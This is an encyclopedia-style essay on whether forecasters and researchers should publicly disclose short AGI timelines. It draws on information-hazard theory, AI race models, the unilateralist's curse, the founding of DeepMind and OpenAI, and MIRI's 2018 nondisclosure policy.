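# Secrecy and open discussion of short AI timelines

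## What people disclose when they say AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies expect it within a few years, but they disagree about whether to say so in public. Some fear that publicity draws money, talent and governments into a race in which each company or state cuts back on safety or caution to avoid falling behind. Others reply that governments and the public cannot prepare for something nobody has told them about, and that outsiders cannot check reasoning that is kept secret.

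It matters exactly what the speaker discloses. "AGI by 2030" can mean that 2030 is the speaker's best guess or that the speaker sees an even chance of AGI by then. "AGI" can mean a machine as capable as an ordinary office worker or one that outperforms the best expert in every field. The speaker may or may not explain the reasoning behind the forecast.

### What counts as AGI

Sources use different capability thresholds. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mostly use "AGI" for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones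 of their own. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The date also depends on whether a forecast concerns the first working system, its widespread use, or its economic effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The first system would probably be inside the company that built it, so staff there could know about it well before anyone else.

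The term is still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud from below and plan for it, even though they couldn't say exactly which step took them into it.

### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and it is most informative when given as probabilities spread over years. A short timeline gives substantial probability to AGI within about ten years of the forecast or, in recent debate, within a few years. Ord, drawing on the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years.

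Take an invented forecaster, Ruth, who in December 2026 holds this view:

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 9% | 49% |
| 2031 | 7% | 56% |
| 2032–2036 | 19% | 75% |
| 2037–2046 | 13% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | 100% |

Ruth's modal (most likely) year for AGI is 2028. Her median year is 2031, when her cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later because her distribution is lopsided, since AGI could take decades but cannot arrive earlier than now. If Ruth tells a journalist "2028", she names a year by the end of which she thinks there is only a 28% chance that AGI will exist. If she says "2031", she leaves out the one-in-ten chance she gives to AGI arriving next year and the one-in-four chance she gives to it not arriving before 2037.

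Real forecasts have this shape. Ord's essay reproduces an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved earlier. In November 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The title "AI 2027" named a year close to the single year its authors thought most likely, as Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Several newspapers then compared that year with later medians, a mistake that the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* set out to correct.

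### Date, kind of reasoning, mechanism

Ruth can disclose three things, and she can stop after any of them. The first is the date, ideally the whole table. The second is the kind of reasoning behind it: surveys of experts, prediction markets, projections of computing power, extrapolated trends, or a technical argument of her own. The third is her mechanism reasons, meaning the technical path she thinks would lead to AGI.

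Suppose someone forecasts that AGI is near because of a technical argument. She has noticed that combining a published but neglected method for giving AI models long-term memory with a certain way of training them would remove what she thinks is the last large obstacle.

If Ruth publishes only the table, a rival laboratory learns nothing about how to build anything. The risk is in how people react to the number. Investors may invest heavily, a government may start a crash programme, and Ruth may look foolish in 2032. Readers can do little with the table except decide whether to trust her.

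She then adds that she relies mainly on a technical argument and hardly at all on trends or surveys. This helps readers weigh her forecast, because they know it doesn't just repeat the same survey as other forecasts. But it also lets a rival infer that there is a technical argument to find. If she had been extrapolating a public trend, saying so would have given away almost nothing.

If she names the memory method and the training, outsiders can finally test her claim by argument or experiment, but a laboratory can also build what she describes. That harm depends only on the method working, whether or not anyone believes her date. If the method fails, a rival mainly loses months of work. The harm from disclosing the date depends on people believing it, and a mistaken forecast that people believe can move as much money as a correct one.

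Forecasters can explain much of their reasoning without revealing how to train a more capable model. Lifland and colleagues published their predicted dates, a set of extrapolations and a filtered version of their forecasting model. They said the piece of evidence that had moved them most was an outside estimate of how fast one company's research was going, and they asked readers to correct their mistakes. This material lets readers dispute the forecast but gives them no new ideas for training a model.

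### Information hazards

The vocabulary for these risks comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition only partly fits timeline forecasts because it excludes false information, and much of the harm people fear from a forecast would follow even if the forecast were wrong.

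Three of Bostrom's types bear directly on AGI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The nearest equivalent for Ruth would be working code or a complete training recipe. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough. Ruth's combination of memory and training, described in two sentences, would be an idea hazard.

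An attention hazard arises when someone points to ideas or data that are already available. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and a pointer shortens that search. Ruth's memory method has been in print for years, but by discussing it she would tell people which of ten thousand papers to read. So the fact that a mechanism is already public does not settle whether discussing it is safe or dangerous. To judge that, someone would have to know how likely others were to find the paper without her.

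Bostrom's paper contains material for both sides and does not weigh these harms against the benefits of information. Clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Ruth runs this risk when she admits to having a technical argument and then declines to give it. In many cases, Bostrom writes, the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. When the danger comes from partial information, supplying more may be the remedy. Policies that restrict information have also often served special interests. Secrecy can also create what Bostrom calls a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions wear away the norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting.

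### The two cases in outline

Both cases are chains of cause and effect. The numbers mark the links that need evidence.

The case for silence is that investors, companies and governments that hear a credible short timeline will believe it (1) and put more money and people into capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, than they otherwise would have (2). The extra effort would bring AGI closer (3), and the sense of a contest would lead rivals to be less cautious (4), so safety researchers would lose time they would have used well (5). Sarma and colleagues endorse part of this, writing that optimistic forecasts drive funding and attract talent, which may accelerate development. Their example comes from the chip industry, where Moore's law began as an observation and became a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The example makes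 the mechanism believable, but it doesn't show how much of today's spending on AI comes from forecasts and how much from products that sell, which link (2) requires.

There are four main arguments for speaking openly about short timelines, and each depends on assumptions. The argument from preparation assumes that officials and the public would learn something they would not otherwise have known (1), act on it (2), and act in ways that help within the time left (3). Assumption (2) is doubtful, because Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. They also find that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models. This matters for the argument from checking, which assumes that competent outsiders would make the effort to look for errors and that forecasters would respond to any errors found (4).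 Publication allows such checking but does not ensure it. The argument from coordination assumes that rivals who share a timeline would use it to agree on restraint rather than as a reason to hurry (5). Moore's law counts against this assumption, because chipmakers kept to the shared curve for fear of falling behind. The argument from honesty assumes that concealment damages trust or the habit of truthfulness (6), although someone who thinks candour is owed to the people affected does not need this assumption.

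A person can accept much of both chains. The case for publishing a date doesn't require publishing a mechanism, and if someone keeps a mechanism quiet because they fear link (3) in the first chain, that fear alone isn't a reason to hide the date.

### Who hears it

Suppose Ruth says publicly that AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. Safety researchers can then drop projects that need ten years to become useful. Capabilities researchers hear that AGI is close, and some may change fields to pursue it. Other researchers may avoid the subject. Bostrom describes a "signaling hazard" in topics that attract cranks, where able academics stay away for fear of looking like cranks and important work goes undone.

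To an investor, the statement that AGI is near means that a market may open within the life of a fund. The same statement may also persuade a safety regulator to hire staff.

Officials can draw different conclusions from the same forecast. Sarma and colleagues want planners to prepare for near-term AGI even if it is unlikely, as they do for a crisis over Taiwan. For that purpose, Ruth's 28% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 matters more than her median. A ministry responsible for industry or defence may see the same table as a reason to build AGI first. In policy exercises that RAND researchers and others ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Ord worries that ministers who hear that experts are deeply uncertain may feel free to believe whichever date suits them.

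The public mostly hears a single number without the probabilities behind it. Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that almost everyone hears "four years" as "between three and five", and most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. A short timeline can therefore build support for precautions now but later discredit the people who called for them, even if the original probabilities were sound.

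Ruth could try to limit who hears the number by briefing officials in private. Investors wouldn't learn it unless someone leaked it, but neither would the outside researchers who might have told the officials that she was wrong.

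## Early warnings and theories of dangerous information, 2000–2017

People who fear that warnings about AI speed up its development often point to how DeepMind and OpenAI began. Both companies have ties to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he came to think that it would probably end in catastrophe unless someone first worked out how to control it. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spent the following years spreading that warning.

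### How the warnings reached DeepMind and OpenAI

The technology investor Peter Thiel gave money to the institute, which ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco and got to know Thiel, who became their first funder. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, the journalist Keach Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them and with inspiring one of the founders. In the *Spectator* article *The end is nigh*, Alton also credits him with a part in the introduction.

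Several people contributed to the founding of OpenAI. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Elon Musk tweeted about the book. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky described the tweet as "heaving a rock through the Overton Window", the range of opinions people can voice without losing respectability. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. When the two men and their co-founders announced OpenAI that December, Musk gave the further reason that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest.

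Yudkowsky's writing had reached some of these people directly. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, had run a reading group on Yudkowsky's site LessWrong at his previous company, according to *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (McGill, 2025), a blogger's digest of Hagey's account.

Altman put the connection most strongly when he tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. A news article reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that this could be read as trolling. Later that February,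 Yudkowsky said on a podcast that he had wept alone at night after OpenAI's creation.

The contacts are well documented. Altman's tweet is good evidence of how he remembered his motives, but he wrote it more than seven years later, about a man who had recently been blaming people like him for humanity's likely end. The 2015 email, which mentions Google and the impossibility of stopping AI, is better evidence of what he thought at the time.

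It is much harder to say whether the companies would have existed without the warnings. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI and were looking for backers. If few investors would listen to such a pitch in 2010, as Altman's tweet implies, the introduction to Thiel may have mattered a great deal, but it may also have only saved them some months of searching. OpenAI had several causes, including Google's purchase of DeepMind, and there is no way to test whether it would have been founded if one of them had been absent. Even if the warnings did produce both companies, they may not have brought AGI closer, because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all publishing AI research in the same years, and much of the talent that went to OpenAI would presumably have worked somewhere else. Someone who accepts that the warnings did bring AGI closer could still prefer a world where people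 who had at least read them ran the leading laboratories.

Neither the tweet nor the email mentions a date. On this evidence, the founders took from the early advocates the idea that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. A rule against publishing timelines would not have kept that idea from them. Some of them also accepted what the advocates said about AGI's power but not their warnings about its danger. Thiel had helped to pay for Yudkowsky's work. By September 2025 he was naming Yudkowsky in a talk as the type of person the Antichrist would be, a Luddite out to stop all science, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

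### A race in which knowledge raises the risk

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied how information affects an AI race that has already started. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model and found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as the teams know more about one another.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone.

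A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own. For *n* teams the winner's safety level, which can never exceed 1, comes out as:

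- µ / (*en*) if no team knows any capability, even its own;
- *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) if each team knows only its own capability *c*;
- *Δ* / *e* if every team knows every capability, where *Δ* is the gap between the best team and the second best.

Take two teams at maximum enmity, with µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.3.

If neither team knows anything, both choose complete safety. Cutting its precautions by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. It would raise the chance of disaster by the same amount, because the team has an even chance of winning and only the winner's precautions matter. Neither team gains by cutting precautions, so A wins and the AI is safe.

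If each knows its own capability, A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.65. A wins by 0.75 to 0.65, with a 25% chance of disaster. Weak teams take the most risk in this case because they have little hope of winning without cutting corners.

If A and B can both see both numbers, A would like to keep its safety level at 0.75, but B could then win by dropping its own to just under 0.55. B would do so, because at maximum enmity it gets nothing if A wins. A therefore has to go lower, and B follows, until A reaches 0.2. At that point B could not get ahead even with no precautions, so A still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

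Knowledge can also make a race safer. If A has 1.8 and B has 0.5, A can see that B is no threat and choose complete safety. If A knew nothing about B, it would choose only 0.9. At these settings, a quarter of two-team races have a gap of at least 1, which is wide enough for the leader to choose complete safety. But the averages in this table show that knowledge does more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones.

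| What teams know | Disaster risk, 1.5 against 1.3 | Disaster risk, 1.8 against 0.5 | Average risk, two teams | Average risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability | 25% | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest at every setting, but the ranking of the last two rows varies. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 0.5, which is low enough that skill counts for little, the risk is 67% for two teams that know everything and 78% for two that know only about themselves.

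The model concerns what teams know about capabilities, mainly their rivals', and teams learn almost nothing about those from a forecast date, so this result gives little reason to withhold AGI timelines. If Ruth, the invented forecaster, announces a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, neither A nor B learns who is ahead. Her forecast could still draw new teams into the race, and the last column suggests how much that might matter, since going from two teams to five raises the average risk by at least 25 percentage points, whatever the teams know. It could also raise enmity if governments start to think that coming second would be a calamity. Armstrong and colleagues did not model how a forecast might affect the number of teams or their enmity.

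Ruth's reasons, by contrast, could help the teams learn their own capabilities. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI research in 2013 was close to their no-information case. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which route led there, so in effect they didn't know their own capabilities. They could learn them from a convincing argument that a particular technical path leads to AGI. In this model, such an argument would move the two teams from the first row of the table to the second before anyone had built anything.

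### When openness about rivals is safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model to allow for it. Two states compete, and a lead in the score now gives only a better chance of winning:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

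The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the level of safety the leader chooses approaches the level given by the earlier formula.

This luck changes the answer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with fairly high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. When luck matters a lot, two evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners, so the ruinous undercutting between A and B mostly doesn't happen. States that know only their own capability are slower to relax, because a weak one can still hope to get lucky against an opponent whose capability it can't see. In both models, states that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that do.

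Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than a thousand. Credible openness would have shown Washington that there was little to catch up with. With Sputnik, openness had the opposite effect. The launch was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one example to fit each situation in the model, so the cases show that the mechanisms are possible but not how often they operate. The missile case is still relevant to AI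 companies, because the information that did the damage was false and Khrushchev had expected it to make the United States give up.

Timelines enter this model through *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress, or feel sure of the technical path, probably also believe that the race is decisive. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast the remaining time quite accurately. By 1944 the bomb was taking 0.4% of American GDP, and the programme continued despite Edward Teller's worry that a test might ignite the atmosphere.

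If they are right, a confident short timeline could create the kind of race in which openness about capabilities does harm. The degree of confidence matters a lot here. Ruth's full table gives a one-in-four chance that AGI takes until 2037 or later, so a government reading it could see that the research is still uncertain. The headline "AGI by 2028" alone suggests that researchers already know what work remains and how long it will take. The headline could affect a government that doesn't believe it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, as a problem for later work, that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

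They also warn that giving in to hype about rapid and certain progress may raise the risk needlessly if the hype is not well founded. It is hard to judge whether it is. Their own example, published in late 2023, was media talk that large language models would soon lead to human-level AI, which they contrasted with an expert survey that had a median of 2060. At the end of 2026, that talk looks much more plausible.

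### One person can decide for everyone

Both race models treat what teams know as given. In practice, it depends partly on decisions to publish, often made by people who could not have stopped the others from publishing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone.

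Suppose that five well-meaning researchers have independently found the same dangerous shortcut to AGI, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has a 90% chance of seeing that publication is a mistake, the chance that all five see it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes, which is enough to make the shortcut public. In this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, the group's behaviour follows its most optimistic member instead of its average one, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

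Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb. They think only four governments knew its mechanism until the late 1970s, and each kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it. In an earlier case, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

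The same arithmetic applies in reverse. Suppose the five researchers have found a warning that the public badly needs, but can release it only if all of them agree. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, there is a 41% chance that the warning never appears. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. Their examples include vetoes in the UN Security Council and a Norse myth in which a single giantess keeps the god Baldr in the underworld by refusing to weep. The rule for release therefore matters as much as anyone's judgement. Letting any employee post a forecast makes it more likely that a dangerous one is published, while requiring approval from every co-author, the employer and its lawyers makes it more likely that a useful one is withheld.

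They propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

- The members of the group can pool what they know and talk it through. This is awkward for secrets, because telling the others may be the very disclosure in dispute.
- Each can correct privately for the curse, by assuming that everyone else has looked at the same question and decided against acting, and then asking whether acting still seems right. In one version of their model a lone decider should act on any positive estimate, but with four deciders each should hold out for an estimate a full standard deviation above zero.
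- They can defer to a vote, a law or an agreed decision-maker. Even "the tallest person decides" would remove the bias, if not the tallest person's mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the principle. It isn't clear that obeying it would have helped in the past, because much progress came from people whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though a vote among officials with access to them would presumably have gone against him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blogger's reply, makes this concession its central argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks are easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse did them good. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So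 Cursed* disputes only the common belief that the curse afflicts any group of independent agents, arguing that people who know they are fallible and allow for it can largely escape.

The model fits timelines imperfectly. The 41% depends on the five making independent errors, but forecasters read the same papers and argue with one another. If all five shared exactly the same blind spots, the figure would fall back to 10%. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, whereas the head of an AI company may say that AGI is near in order to raise money. The curse is strongest for a secret that few people hold and nobody can take back, which describes Ruth's technical shortcut much better than her date. Once twenty forecasters have published dates, a twenty-first protects very little by keeping quiet.

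### Open about what?

OpenAI's launch started an argument about whether AI research should be open, and in *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) found safety researchers divided over it. Many people feared what would happen if a few organisations could build AGI and choose its values. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes between openness about a laboratory's code and scientific ideas, its safety methods, its capabilities, and its goals, and reaches a different conclusion about each.

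Open code and science worry him most. He thinks a laboratory that publishes more probably speeds up progress a little, but he gives that effect relatively little weight. He is more concerned that if everyone has the same algorithms, the leading laboratories will end up close together. If a system needs six more months of work on its controls after everything else is ready, a laboratory with a two-year lead can take the time, but one with a two-week lead can't unless it is willing to let someone less careful finish first. The same applies to a precaution that makes an AI run a hundred times slower.

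Sharing safety methods seems "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as not too much other information leaks out with them. He suspects that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about performance, because performance is tested constantly, so outside critics should help safety work most. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and who governs it, because a laboratory that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it.

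Bostrom defines openness about capabilities to include "the expected timeline for further advances", and he finds its effects mixed. Outsiders who know what is coming can plan for it, and more accurate forecasts of the risk could bring money into safety research when it is needed. Governments would also find it easier to see when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on who would control AI otherwise. But he says that in some models this openness could make the race fiercer, and he cites *Racing to the Precipice* elsewhere in the article. He leans towards thinking that more foresight does good overall. He also notes that society could get the benefits for planning by knowing only a laboratory's plans and capabilities, without any detailed technical information, which is close to saying that Ruth should publish her table and keep her mechanism to herself.

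Bostrom sets out two views on who should be included in the discussion and doesn't choose between them. Some would brief only the audiences they expect to be constructive, and might cite the European fight over genetically modified crops as a warning against wider debate. Others would say the stakes are too high for programmers, chief executives and officials to decide among themselves.

Bostrom mostly considers what openness does for the world and sets aside the tactical advantages it may have for a particular laboratory, which can be considerable. In October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that releasing a small open model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduces it. It shows that OpenAI planned to reduce competition by publishing a model,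 whereas Bostrom feared that open models would increase competition. The email is not evidence that the plan worked.

### Waiting for permission to worry

People often don't act on what they learn, though these theories assume they do. Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay of October 2017 tries to explain why, starting with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. People don't want to be seen panicking over nothing, so each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others look calm.

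In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else hears it, so a person can leave without looking foolish. He argues that AGI will never have such an alarm. Each sign of progress will be open to dispute, and experts will keep saying that AGI is far away because they don't know how to build it with current tools. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one.

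Yudkowsky doesn't think the people who say AGI is decades away have worked out their estimates. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He also cites a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation within 121 years, while colleagues who were asked about every task gave the same chance within 44 years. One reader of his essay pointed out that the first group had just answered a series of questions about particular occupations, each harder to automate than the last, and may have been trying to stay consistent with those answers. The gap still suggests the estimates were not very reliable.

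The essay's most useful contribution to the dispute over disclosure is a test for people who feel too unsure about timing to act. Yudkowsky asks them to imagine that they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone else on Earth thinks so too, and that everyone agrees on what should be done in that case. If acting now feels quite different, uncertainty about the date wasn't what held them back. On this account, a forecast may have no effect if officials only read it in private briefings, but discussing it openly could change what they all feel able to do.

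More forecasts would not necessarily serve as an alarm. Another reader observed that people leave a building when the bell rings partly because schools have drilled them to. Government ministers have had no similar training in responding to a forecast's median year. People also take an alarm less seriously if it rings every year. Yudkowsky gave no forecast of his own for when AGI would arrive. He thought people could rarely predict with confidence whether a technology would or would not arrive more than a year or two ahead, and that work on safety should start immediately, whatever the date. The evidence on one of his predictions is mixed. He expected that saying "AGI in ten years" would become respectable only very near the end, if at all. By 2026, company heads and forecasters were publicly predicting AGI in much less than ten years, though many other experts still disagreed.

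Yudkowsky wanted the urgency to be public, but he did not want everything public. He remarks in passing in the essay that the project that eventually gets to AGI might publish its theories before proving them, "although I hope not". A year later his institute stopped publishing most of its new research by default.

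## Short timelines with undisclosed reasons, 2017–2019

MIRI began keeping more of its research private in April 2017. It announced this in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), where it also told the public that its timelines had become shorter. Senior staff had come to think early AGI was more likely, and they pointed to the money and talent flowing into AI, to leading groups that now openly aimed at AGI, and to signs that such groups could make a profit. They also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had gone in a few months from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best without any major new idea. MIRI added in a footnote that the list was "far from exhaustive".

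In 2017 MIRI published a forecast and some of the reasons for it. The researchers disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on AGI not having arrived by 2035. MIRI also said that it would keep a new line of safety research private until at least late 2017, partly to lower the risk of bringing AGI slightly closer.

### What MIRI stopped publishing

On 22 November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in the institute's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, in a field where researchers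 routinely post their papers online.

Soares calls this research "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example is infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out clear concepts that let a modern student avoid that confusion. MIRI wanted to do the same for questions such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

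He gives five reasons for the policy. The first is haste. Staff thought AGI would probably cause a catastrophe unless someone did this work first, and they didn't know how long they had.

The second is that half-finished ideas are of little use to other people. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later compressed them into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI was still at the stage of Faraday's notebooks. Few machine learning researchers used the theories MIRI had already published, and many who had read its papers misunderstood their purpose.

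Third, he thought insights would come faster if staff spent less time explaining them and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

The fourth reason is danger, which Soares illustrates with two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation. It makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, so nobody could misuse it to build faster systems. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble, and researchers who knew this tended to avoid ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely in rooms and at retreats that the institute set aside, where everyone understood that no ideas would leave.

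The fifth reason was that the new policy let researchers wait until someone wanted to publish an idea before considering whether it was dangerous. Previously, they had asked themselves this before mentioning the idea to a colleague. Waiting saved effort even when the worry turned out to be silly.

The first three reasons would apply just as well to research that could never help anyone build AGI. The other two depend on a fear of danger, but Soares's evidence for them is about how researchers felt and worked. He does not identify a MIRI result that would have sped up AI, and he says he is describing his own thinking rather than giving an argument that should persuade any rational person. His reasons make a fairly strong case for letting a small team work undisturbed, but they are much weaker evidence that MIRI had something dangerous to hide.

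MIRI's policy covered research results and did not forbid staff to say when they expected AGI. It also allowed exceptions, and one researcher who joined later arranged with MIRI for his work to stay public by default.

Soares writes that many people at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but that the staff were uncertain and disagreed. He adds that he would not be comfortable with "a course of action that is safe only in worlds where timelines are short", by which he means publishing freely. If a theoretical idea needed ten years to get from a MIRI paper into practical AI, the paper couldn't hasten AGI that was five years away, and MIRI might as well publish it, but the paper would have time to do harm if AGI was twenty years away. The risk of helping capabilities research was therefore greater if AGI was far away, so the announcement was not a hint that MIRI thought AGI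 was near.

A policy against disclosing results can still affect forecasts. A researcher who thinks AGI is near because of a colleague's discovery may say when she expects it without revealing the discovery.

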